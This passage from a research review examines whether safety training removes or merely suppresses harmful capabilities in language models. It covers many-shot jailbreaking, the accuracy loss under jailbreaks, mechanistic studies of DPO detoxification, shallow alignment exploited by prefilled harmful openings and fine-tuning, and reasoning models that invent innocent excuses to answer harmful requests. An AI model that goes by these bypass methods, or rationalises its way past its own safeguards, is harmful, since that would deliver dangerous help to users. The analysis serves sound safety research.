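Suppose K is 1, p_own is 0.9 and p_other is 0.1, so that each example multiplies the odds on the behaviour by 9. With a prior of 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9, and one example makes them even. If safety training cuts the starting odds a thousandfold, to 1 to 9,000, the prompt needs ln 1000 / ln 9, or about 3.1, more examples to reach even odds. The same logarithm is why a short prompt is sufficient in Wolf and colleagues' theorem. If training leaves the prior unchanged but cuts p_own to 0.3, no number of examples can raise the probability above 0.3.

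| Examples in the prompt | No safety training | Prior odds cut a thousandfold | p_own cut to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Measuring the ceiling distinguishes a lower prior from a loss of knowledge, because a lower prior only delays the rise, while a loss of knowledge lowers the ceiling.

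The efficiency K makes the curve harder to interpret. If K were 0.035, offsetting the thousandfold cut would take about 90 extra examples instead of three, and the curve might not level out before the prompt reached the model's maximum length. If K were zero, examples would have no effect, and the curve would be flat regardless of the model's knowledge.

### Small models trained on invented data

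Arora and colleagues first tested the formula in a setting where they knew the right answer. They generated text from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step, sampling each equally often. They trained small transformers of GPT-2's design on this text, with 1 to 16 layers and about 8 to 114 million parameters, and gave each size roughly the same amount of computation. Each test prompt contained a series of short sequences from one process, and they measured the probability the transformers assigned to the correct last symbol of each sequence.

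Models with fewer than three layers did not learn from the examples. For the others, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, which matches how the researchers had mixed the data. Longer examples gave a higher K. These results are a reasonable check that the fitted values measure what their names suggest, at least on data of this kind.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on samples from one favoured process, using between 1% and 100% as much data as five passes through the pretraining set. Small amounts strongly changed the prior but not the knowledge of each process. Past a certain amount, the prior moved abruptly to the favoured process, and heavier training also lowered p_own for the other four. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors moved, but p_own changed after about the same number of examples at every model size.

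For DPO, the researchers used samples from the favoured process as the preferred answers and samples from the other four as the rejected ones. DPO changed more of the models' knowledge than fine-tuning did, with only a tenth as much data. It also lowered p_own for the favoured process, which resembles the failure that Razin and colleagues studied, where preferred answers become less likely along with rejected ones. In further runs where the smaller models had too little pretraining, DPO completely destroyed their knowledge of the favoured process.

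Only DPO directly lowers the probability of rejected samples, so it plausibly changes the model's knowledge more than other methods do. But the fitted values are least reliable where the effect is largest. As DPO training continued, the formula's typical error rose from 5–7% of the average probability to 10–14%, and the other formulas that Arora and colleagues tried did no better.

This training also differs from safety training. The DPO prompts contained only a start-of-document marker, with no request to refuse, so training penalized text from the four other processes regardless of context. A chat model has to refuse some requests about chemistry and answer others, so safety training creates much less pressure to damage the underlying knowledge.

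### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Base with its Instruct version, which Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They used two sets of ordinary reasoning questions, three sets of statements expressing Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic attitudes, and one set of harmful requests.

On all four unsafe sets, Instruct had a lower prior than Base. But with enough examples, the fitted probability that the text called for the unsafe behaviour came close to its maximum in both versions. Arora and colleagues take this, along with their synthetic results, as evidence that instruction tuning changes only the prior over tasks, not the knowledge of them.

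A probability that climbs to its maximum isn't enough to support that conclusion. In the last column of the table above, the model also becomes practically certain that the text calls for the behaviour, yet it produces a correct example only 30% of the time. p_own is the relevant number for knowledge, and an appendix to the paper gives its fitted values for both versions.

For the three attitudes, p_own was between 0.53 and 0.63 in Base and between 0.98 and 1 in Instruct. Instruct was less likely to express these attitudes but expressed them more consistently once the examples called for them, as the low-prior view predicts. For the two reasoning sets, p_own also rose, from 0.53 to 0.89 and from 0.23 to 0.39. For the harmful requests, the category that matters most for misuse, it fell from 0.85 to 0.39, which taken at face value is a loss of knowledge.

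The face-value reading is probably wrong. For the harmful requests, the researchers scored only the probability of a fixed opening phrase of a compliant reply. A value of 0.39 may mean that Instruct tends to begin its compliant replies differently, and it doesn't measure whether the model could write the rest. The formula also fit the harmful requests poorly. Its typical error for Instruct was 19% of the average probability, compared with about 2% on the attitudes, and for four of the six other models tested it was above 50%. The comparison therefore supports the low-prior view for attitudes but doesn't settle whether it holds for dangerous content.

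Arora and colleagues report that three rival formulas, none of which contains a prior, fit the curves about as well as the Bayesian formula. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 16.3% for the Bayesian formula and between 16.0% and 16.8% for the others. On the synthetic data, the Bayesian formula was best at predicting a whole curve from its first 5%, but given the first 10%, a simple power law did better for the larger models. They therefore say that their results are compatible with a Bayesian account and do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

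The other caveat is that developers may have used too little computation for instruction tuning, compared with pretraining, to change the models' knowledge. If so, heavier safety training might also lower p_own, as heavier fine-tuning did in the synthetic models.

### Later evidence for and against

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, partly support the division between prior and evidence. They varied the number of examples in the prompt and the strength of activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's activations to shift its behaviour. In their model, steering changes the prior on a persona, examples supply evidence for it, and the two effects add in log odds. They fitted this model to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on five personas, three of them the same dark attitudes that Arora and colleagues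 used. For steering strengths left out of the fit, its predictions correlated with the language model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average.

They also found that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, so a low prior is a better defence than the simple formula suggests. In the earlier case, one example was enough to bring the odds to even. If, say, evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, a thousandfold cut in the prior would raise that requirement to about 17 examples, instead of about four.

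However, the study couldn't have detected a loss of knowledge. The researchers chose behaviours that they expected the model to show nearly 100% of the time within 128 examples, which excluded any behaviour they expected to level off at a lower rate. They also didn't compare models before and after safety training.

*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares small transformers before and after further training on a task unrelated to safety. The models predicted labels that followed either a simple family of rules or a richer one. The choice of data in further training changed the models' implied prior on the richer rules, while the choice of objective changed how sharp their predictions were. The researchers could still decode the response that training had apparently removed, and could recover most of it. This agrees with the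 low-prior view, though a toy problem about rules is weak evidence about chat models.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) presents evidence against the claim that training can change only the prior. Earlier work had suggested that fine-tuning moves the starting level of the curve but not its slope, so each added example of bad behaviour remains as effective as before. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, some of them ordinary conversations and others long prompts full of bad behaviour followed by a proper reply.

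The slope became much flatter on all four test sets, and on some it disappeared. In the longest prompts tested, with up to 48 examples, jailbreaks went from working often to almost never working. The model could still learn harmless tasks from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. The researchers tested only one fairly small model, with a context of about 8,000 tokens, so the result may not carry over to models with far longer contexts.

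This is close to the defence that the mixture picture recommends, in which bad text in the prompt stops counting as evidence about how the model itself should behave. In Arora and colleagues' formula, the training either lowered K for such examples or closed the gap between p_own and p_other. Either change would flatten the curve, so the curve can't be used to tell whether the model ignores the examples or has lost the knowledge. With so little training, it is much more likely that the model ignores the examples. A tester would have to check this with another form of elicitation, such as fine-tuning the model on harmful answers.

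The theory behind all these curves is still disputed. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes the mechanism of many-shot attacks as unexplained and favours another account, in which examples in a prompt act like a temporary round of fine-tuning. If that account is right, a fitted prior may describe where the curve starts without corresponding to anything the network computes.

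### The jailbreak tax

Most of these experiments measured a single word or an opening phrase, so they don't show how good a jailbroken model's full answers are. The quality of those answers more directly affects how much a user could gain from them.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, studied it with questions that have checkable answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless biology or mathematics questions, either through a standing instruction or through fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which set off the refusals that the model already had. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and computed

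$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{baseline accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{baseline accuracy}}.$$

For the Llama models, the baseline is the same model before it learned to refuse. The jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, so the tax is separate from how often a jailbreak works. A tax of 91% would reduce Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from its usual 93.9% to about 8%.

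The jailbreak tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely between methods. It was largest, at up to 92%, when a second language model rewrote the request. A countermanding instruction caused no loss, and further fine-tuning and prompts with many examples caused little. On Claude, two rewriting methods got answers more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26%. That drop was measured against accuracy on problems reworded around harmless oddities such as unicorns, so strange wording alone doesn't explain it. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between the tax and a method's success rate, the difficulty of the problems or the size of the model.

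The methods that reduce accuracy least are the most informative about the low-prior view. If one way around a refusal recovers nearly all of a model's normal accuracy, the model still had the ability, and the losses under other methods come from those methods. A large loss under one method is therefore poor evidence that safety training removed anything. Evidence of removal would require every serious attempt to elicit the ability, including retraining, to fall short of the original model's performance.

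A high jailbreak tax, meaning a large drop in accuracy after a jailbreak, is evidence against a loose version of the low-prior view, in which a jailbreak simply restores the model's usual answer. The prompt has to make compliance probable and also make a correct answer probable given compliance. If a language model continues text in a way that is consistent with what came before, a convoluted prompt may make a careless answer the likely continuation. The prompt may also distract the model, or the rewriting may have garbled the question. Nikolić and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these explanations.

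They also don't cover the most important case, in which real safety training targets the knowledge being tested. The Llama models learned to refuse harmless topics through a short instruction or brief fine-tuning, so it is not very surprising that they could still do mathematics. Claude's refusals came from real safety training, but that training was never aimed at arithmetic.

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found a much smaller loss of accuracy in stronger models (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, to five Claude models on five sets of harmless biology questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%, and only 2% under the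 strongest automated attack.

This conflicts with Nikolić and colleagues' finding that the jailbreak tax is as high for larger models as for smaller ones. The mix of attacks probably explains part of the difference. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in some kind of code, and when Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models, success in decoding the request correlated strongly with accuracy on the question (r = 0.79). A weak model often fails because it can't work out the question. Better decoding removes that loss, but it wouldn't help if another model had garbled the request.

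Jailbreaks reduced performance more on reasoning than on recall. The average loss across models was 21.8% on the set that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that required the least, although Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they had only five sets to compare. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a handful of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. They ran this test on a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.6, which lacks the usual training to refuse. Such a model has little tendency to refuse, so the loss presumably comes from the burden of the prompt itself.

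The trend increases the risk of misuse, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks to degrade a model's answers. But their main result is weaker evidence than it appears about what safety training does to knowledge, because their baseline is the safety-trained model answering harmless questions without a jailbreak. If safety training had erased some piece of dangerous knowledge, that knowledge would be missing from both the baseline and the jailbroken answers, and the tax would still be close to zero.

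A direct measurement would test the same model on the harmful tasks themselves, with and without safety training, and compare the best answers that testers could get from each version. Outside researchers rarely have the version without safety training, and Nikolić and colleagues ask leading developers to provide access to it for this purpose.

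## What safety training changes inside a model and in its replies

A model's answers can't show how training suppressed a behaviour. When the weights are public, researchers can compare the model's internal activity and word-by-word probabilities before and after training to look for where the suppression acts.

### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied swearing, insults and other toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. For each token it reads, the model keeps a list of 1,024 numbers called the residual stream, and each of its 24 layers adds something to that list. Part of every layer is a block of 4,096 neurons. A neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it becomes active, and a value vector v, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation m:

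$$m = f(x \cdot k), \qquad x \rightarrow x + m\,v.$$

Here x is the stream, and f is a fixed function that stays close to zero unless x and k point in similar directions. The neuron multiplies the weight of each possible next word w by exp(m e_w·v), where e_w is the vector that represents w. A neuron whose value vector points towards swearwords therefore makes swearing more likely whenever it is active.

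To find such neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's final residual stream to tell toxic online comments from harmless ones. It was 94% accurate. The classifier amounts to a direction in the space of possible streams, and the researchers picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to that direction. They translated some of these vectors into words and found that they mostly promoted swearwords, insults and sexual terms. Subtracting just one of the vectors from the final stream lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305, as scored by an automated detector on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

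The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic. Toxicity fell to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The weights hardly changed. Every parameter vector, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, pointed in almost the same direction as before (cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction).

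But the toxic neurons had become less active. Tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers combined to shift the residual stream away from the regions where the toxic neurons respond. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset, and conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic capability without removing it. For example, if e_w·v is 3 for some swearword, a neuron with an activation of 1 multiplies the word's weight by about 20. If the offset lowers the activation to 0.2, the neuron multiplies the weight by only 1.8. The value vector is unchanged, but the word's weight is 11 times smaller.

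When Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, slightly above its original level, with no further loss of fluency. This shows that the neurons could still do what they did before. The small change in the weights doesn't prove this by itself, since it was also enough to cut toxicity by more than half.

All this looks like a lowered prior. The offset was fairly consistent across prompts, much like the steering vectors that change the prior on a persona in Bigelow and colleagues' model. It also worked on prompts very unlike the Wikipedia sentences in the training data, so it wasn't tied to one context. The toxic words remained likely candidates. In three examples from Lee and colleagues, the swearword that GPT-2 had ranked first as the next word fell only to third or fourth place.

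The experiment is less convincing as an explanation of jailbreaks, which is how Lee and colleagues present it. They restored the toxicity by editing weights, not with a prompt, and GPT-2 was never a chat model that refuses requests. Any model trained on web text learns the common swearwords, and nothing in the experiment's training pushed GPT-2 to forget them. The result may not apply to a dangerous technique that appeared only a few times in a model's training data.

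### Disputes about the mechanism

Later studies agree that DPO leaves the toxic capability in place, but disagree on how DPO suppresses it. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each pre-DPO model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations. This change produced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, which suggests that DPO does not work mainly by quieting these neurons.

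| Model | Before DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Every neuron that became less toxic changed | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |

Most of the reduction came from slight changes in many other neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all neurons pushed the residual stream less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed it more. The two effects largely cancelled out, leaving a net reduction.

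Yang and colleagues sort the neurons whose contribution became less toxic into four groups, based on whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. They report that the four groups together match or exceed the effect of DPO. This is less surprising than it seems, because together the groups contain every neuron whose contribution became less toxic. The more important finding is that DPO spreads the change widely across neurons.

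Lee and colleagues' earlier reactivation test showed that the toxic neurons still work, but restoring toxicity through those neurons doesn't mean that DPO had reduced it through them.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues reduced toxicity without any training. They adjusted the activations of 55% of the neurons, slightly raising those of neurons that pointed away from toxicity and lowering those of neurons that pointed towards it. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, which again suggests a lowered prior, since a small shift along one direction can replace DPO. They call the harmful capabilities "merely thinly masked" and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the network could expose them. They didn't test that suggestion, and a change spread over half the network might equally survive damage to any one part of it.

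*IF-GUIDE* (2025) reports a different result for where DPO acts in Pythia-1B, another small open model. It examines what the model would predict as the next word if it stopped after each layer. With or without DPO, the model began to favour toxic words at around layer 10. The two versions differed only in the last three layers, where DPO lowered the average probability of toxic words from 0.16 to 0.13. This may not contradict the other studies, because small changes can build up over many layers before they affect the predicted word. Yang and colleagues also found that the reduction grew towards the later layers.

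Treating toxicity as a single direction is also a simplification. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) finds several toxic directions in GPT-2 that recur across its layers. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions instead of one, the same neuron could be toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, and their four groups of neurons were no longer consistent.

The details of the mechanism are therefore unsettled, but none of these studies gives reason to think that DPO erased what the models knew. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from the view that DPO and similar methods change the likelihood of outputs without erasing the knowledge behind them. It proposes training that removes the internal features that distinguish toxic continuations from harmless ones.

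### The first few tokens of a reply

Chat models usually begin their refusals with the same few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports how the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B replied to 330 harmful requests. The Llama model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

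The researchers then made the base models start each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Instructions rarely follow an apology in ordinary writing, so a base model that starts with an apology will usually go on to refuse. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its first words.

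To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model one token at a time. They needed harmful answers that the chat models wouldn't write themselves, so they generated them with a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each position k in such an answer y to a request x, they gave both models the request and the answer's first k − 1 tokens, and computed

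$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

This is the same KL divergence as in the training penalty, but measured one token at a time. In both pairs of models, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were fairly close to the base model's. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

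A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training can therefore make a harmful reply a million times less likely by making only its first token a million times less likely. If something gets the model past that token, the rest of the reply is as likely as it was in the base model.

Llama 2 7B Chat's suppression of harmful replies depended partly on the first few words. Under normal conditions, the model gave harmful replies to almost none of the requests. When its reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce a harmful reply 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%, barely higher than with 20, so in about four cases out of ten the model gave no harmful reply even after a long harmful opening.

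Qi and colleagues found further evidence when they fine-tuned the chat model on harmful examples. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. A version that limited how much the probabilities could change, mainly for the first five tokens, raised it only to 4.6%.

### Why the effect is shallow

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. People who write sample answers don't write replies that begin with harmful instructions and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward rarely has one to penalise.

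The formula for the best solution under a KL penalty shows how much this matters. In the earlier example, a penalty of 10λ cut the probability of a harmful answer from 20% to about 1 in 88,000. Suppose that after a harmful opening the starting model changes course and refuses 1% of the time, and that the reward treats this as favourably as an ordinary refusal. At the optimum, the trained model would then change course with a probability of

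$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\,e^{-10}} \approx 99.6\%.$$

The ideal solution isn't shallow in this case. But if a model starts a harmful answer only once in 88,000 attempts, training gives it almost no opportunity to learn what to do next and almost no reward for getting it right.

Two later papers describe a similar problem in the training signal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that later tokens receive weaker updates under supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, partly because early tokens affect every prediction after them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that training has little effect on the later tokens of a refusal in models that continue consistently from what they have already written. Once such a model has started to refuse, the rest of the refusal is already likely, so there is little left to correct.

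### A low prior also predicts a shallow effect

Shallow alignment could reflect either a barrier that guards only the beginning of a reply or a lowered prior on harmful content. Comparing the base and chat models token by token can't separate these explanations, because both would produce much the same curve. In Wolf and colleagues' mixture picture, suppose the harmful component has a weight of 20% in the base model and 1 in 88,000 in the chat model, and that each token of a harmful opening is 20 times as likely under that component as under the harmless one. Five tokens multiply the odds by 3.2 million. The odds that the text comes from the harmful component are then 800,000 to 1 in the base model and about 36 to 1 in the chat model, so both models will continue in nearly the same way, although they differed enormously before the first token.

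Qi and colleagues' attempt to deepen the training is more informative. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests, training it to refuse immediately half the time and after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer the other half. They added ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

Fine-tuning on this small amount of data cut the rate of harmful replies from 42.1% to 2.8% after a five-token harmful opening, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after a 40-token one. It also helped against attacks that don't supply the opening directly. The success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for an automated search for text to append to the request, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for attacks that vary how the program samples tokens. Answers to ordinary requests became only slightly worse.

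A lower prior alone can't easily explain this result. If 40 harmful tokens each counted as strong evidence for the harmful component, no realistic reduction in its starting weight could outweigh them. More likely, the model learned that a harmful opening is no reason to continue harmfully, much as Ackerman and Panickssery's model learned to disregard bad examples in its prompt. So Qi and colleagues' findings fit both descriptions. Harmful replies have a low prior, and the model has also learned a barrier against them, but only in the contexts that training covered. This limit resembles what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization, except that the opening is unfamiliar rather than the language or encoding.

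Deepening the barrier still does not amount to removing the harmful knowledge. The improved model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, though in several cases less than the original. A high KL divergence late in a reply shows that the chat model would now write something different at that point, which is possible whether or not it has kept the knowledge.

### Has safety training become deeper since 2024?

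Researchers have since extended the suppression further into replies in several ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models with DPO in stages. Between positions 20 and 100 of a reply, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens averaged 9.0 across three models, up from 3.3 with standard DPO. The models trained in stages were also more robust when a reply began with harmful text.

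*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models already have the information they would need to stop. A simple classifier could detect harmful output from a model's internal state, and the signal grew clearer as the reply went on. The signal was strong only when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the state at that point. It was much weaker at the last word of the reply. If this holds generally, a model that continues a harmful answer still registers the harm internally, but its trained response to harm isn't active in the middle of a reply.

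Some newer models are less likely to continue from a bad start. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) placed models partway through a course of misaligned actions and measured how often they declined to continue it. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, declined about 58% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 92% and GPT-5.2 about 94%. Release date predicted a model's performance better than size did. The tests covered models' own misbehaviour rather than their answers to harmful requests, so the results can't be compared directly with Qi and colleagues' numbers. They are still a reason not to assume that every current model's safety training is as shallow as Llama 2's.

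Researchers still mostly treat shallow alignment as the norm. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews the evidence and calls deep alignment "an open challenge". It notes that about ten harmful training examples have been enough to undo safety training.

### Reasoning training and self-jailbreaking

Reasoning models begin a reply by writing out a chain of thought before they answer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that their developers had trained on mathematics, code or similar problems. Given 313 plainly harmful requests with no jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time. Before the reasoning training, the models did so less than 5% of the time.

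Yong and Bach describe these earlier models as safety-aligned, though they call them "base models", a term that usually means models fresh from pretraining. For four of the nine, they list Qwen2.5-Instruct, a chat model, as the starting point. A rate below 5% would also be very odd for a model without safety training, since Qi and colleagues measured 68.6% and 85.4% for such models on a different set of requests. So the comparison is mainly between safety-trained models and the same models after reasoning training. For the two models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the paper lists the starting points only as "Qwen" and "Llama-3.1". If those two were built from pretrained-only versions, their high rates would reflect a lack of earlier safety training rather than a loss of it.

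The main figures also depend on a low threshold for harm. A judge model (GPT-5) scored each answer from 1 to 5, and anything above 1 counted as harmful. A score of 2 can mean a mostly unhelpful answer with a single useful detail. But the low threshold doesn't fully explain the figures, because when s1.1-7B, one of the Qwen-based models, had generated reasons to help, about 90% of its answers scored 3, meaning an accurate outline with some specific details.

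In many of the chains of thought, the model supplied an innocent reason that the user had not given, for example that the user might be a security professional or that the request might be for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. In more than 85% of these cases, the chain of thought also identified the request as harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked three of the reasoning models to classify the requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

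Yong and Bach found one direction in s1.1-7B's activations that tracked compliance and another that tracked the perceived harm of a request. In 102 hand-annotated examples, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. When they regenerated the sentence until it no longer contained a rationalisation, both scores barely changed. Pushing the activations back towards perceived harm made the model refuse more often, even after it had written the rationalisation. The absolute level of perceived harm was less reliable, because it depended on how they found the direction. One method suggested that the model initially represented the requests as safe and another suggested that it represented them as harmful, although both showed a drop at the self-jailbreaking sentences.

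But self-jailbreaking explains only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. In the rest, the models complied without making excuses. Before s1.1-7B had written any reasoning, its compliance score was already far higher than that of the Qwen model it came from. Reasoning training seems to have made it more willing to help with anything, and the rationalisations then increased that willingness.

A lowered prior explains part of this well. The reasoning data for s1.1 contained only about a thousand science problems and puzzles, and Yong and Bach found none of the phrases typical of self-jailbreaking in it. Such data could hardly have taught a model the contents of hundreds of harmful answers, so the model must already have been able to write most of them. A general shift towards compliance made them likely again. The chain of thought worked somewhat like a jailbreak prompt the model wrote for itself.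 Self-jailbreaking sentences also got past the safety training of the original Qwen model and of models from other families when the researchers appended them to harmful requests.

There are also signs of a context-limited barrier. If safety training mostly taught the starting models to open a reply with a refusal, opening with a long stretch of reasoning instead would bypass much of what they learned. Yong and Bach mention an earlier finding that reasoning models became substantially safer when researchers prevented them from thinking first, as this explanation predicts. They attribute the finding to the absence of self-jailbreaking, but both explanations could be true.

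Reasoning training had made refusals improbable without removing the ability to refuse, just as safety training had done with harmful answers. When Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of reasoning about safety mixed into the original data, its rate of harmful answers was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% without them, and its performance on mathematics and science didn't suffer. About 37% of the chains of thought that ended in a safe answer still contained excuses. Against various jailbreaks, the rate of harmful answers was between 14% and 20%.

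Other researchers have applied safety training to the model's reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a KL divergence from the starting model that is high throughout the reasoning and answer on safety-related requests, but low on general requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. The change due to safety training then spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The paper presents this as removing the single weak point at the start of a reply. However, much still depends on the decision, because overwriting it could make the reply safer or less safe. Training also made the reply after the decision more resistant.

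## Text a model saw only as something to avoid

In most of the experiments so far, the model had already learned in pretraining the ability that later training suppressed. To test whether training against a text can also teach the model that text, a researcher needs text that appears nowhere else in the training data, so Roger used random passwords.

### The password experiment

Each password was a random sequence of 16 tokens from a set of 26. A model that has memorised nothing can do no better than give each token a probability of 1/26 at every position. Roger put the word "regular" or "reverse" in front of each password and used three kinds of password.

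| Kind | Training after "regular" | Training after "reverse" | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | To write it | None | 8,192 in the first phase, never repeated |
| Useful-negative | To avoid it | To write it | 2,432, each repeated 60 times |
| Held-out-negative | To avoid it | None | 128, each repeated 60 times |

The held-out passwords are the test, because the model met them only as wrong answers. Training had three phases:

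1. Roger fine-tuned the model to predict random passwords after "regular", until it did as well as a model can without memorising anything.
2. He applied DPO to pairs of passwords after "regular", with a random password as the preferred answer and a negative one as the rejected answer. The model learned to recognise the negative passwords and make them extremely unlikely. He froze the second half of the network during this phase.
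3. He trained the model to write the useful-negative passwords after "reverse", while continuing to train it on the first two tasks.

In the third phase, the model could learn only to recite the useful-negative passwords, or it could learn the more general rule that "reverse" means producing whatever it had learned to avoid after "regular". That rule would also make the held-out passwords more likely.

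In Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, they did become slightly more likely. Over eight runs, their likelihood after "reverse" averaged 13% above the level without memorisation (p < 0.0003).

At one point in both the paper and the forum post, *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger writes that he froze the first half of the network. This is almost certainly a slip, because his description of the method in both versions has him freezing the second half, and his reason for freezing only fits the second half. If the network stored the passwords in its last layer, no later layer could turn avoidance into recall in another context. Freezing the later layers forced the network to store them in earlier layers.

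### How large the effect is

The 13% improvement in Roger's abstract is per token, because his metric averages log-probabilities over tokens, although his wording, that the model can guess passwords 13% more often than by chance, sounds like it refers to whole passwords. The typical probability of the correct next token rose from 3.85% to about 4.35%. Over 16 tokens, this compounds to 1.13¹⁶, or about 7. A typical held-out password therefore became about seven times as likely, a bigger change than the abstract suggests, but its probability rose only from 1 in 4.4 × 10²² to about 1 in 6.2 × 10²¹, which is still too low to help anyone guess it.

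Roger also took each run's figure from the moment in the third phase when the held-out passwords were most likely, which biases the result upwards. When he applied the same measure to random passwords, they came out slightly below chance, so the bias doesn't explain the effect. But the increase was temporary, and one of the improvements he hoped for was a setup in which the network settles into using negative knowledge.

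The effect appeared in only some of the Pythia models Roger tried, and only when held-out passwords made up less than 25% of the negative ones. It also required the two prefixes as well as the freeze. Roger expects the freeze to matter less in much larger networks, but he didn't test any.

The experiment shows that a model can generate text it saw only with the lowest possible reward. It provides very little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training, and Roger himself calls the underlying worry "quite speculative".

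### Why avoiding a string requires storing it

A model can learn to avoid a broad category, such as swearwords, by using distinctions it already makes. A random password belongs to no such category, so to make it less likely than all other passwords, the model has to recognise that particular password, and its weights must contain some record of it.

The model may have stored only part of each negative password, because making one token very unlikely is enough to make the whole password very unlikely. Fewer than 1% of random passwords share their first four tokens with any of the 2,560 negative ones. A network could therefore avoid nearly all the negative passwords by memorising the first five tokens of each and making the fifth very unlikely. Roger reports only averages over all 16 positions, so his results don't show how much of each password the model stored.

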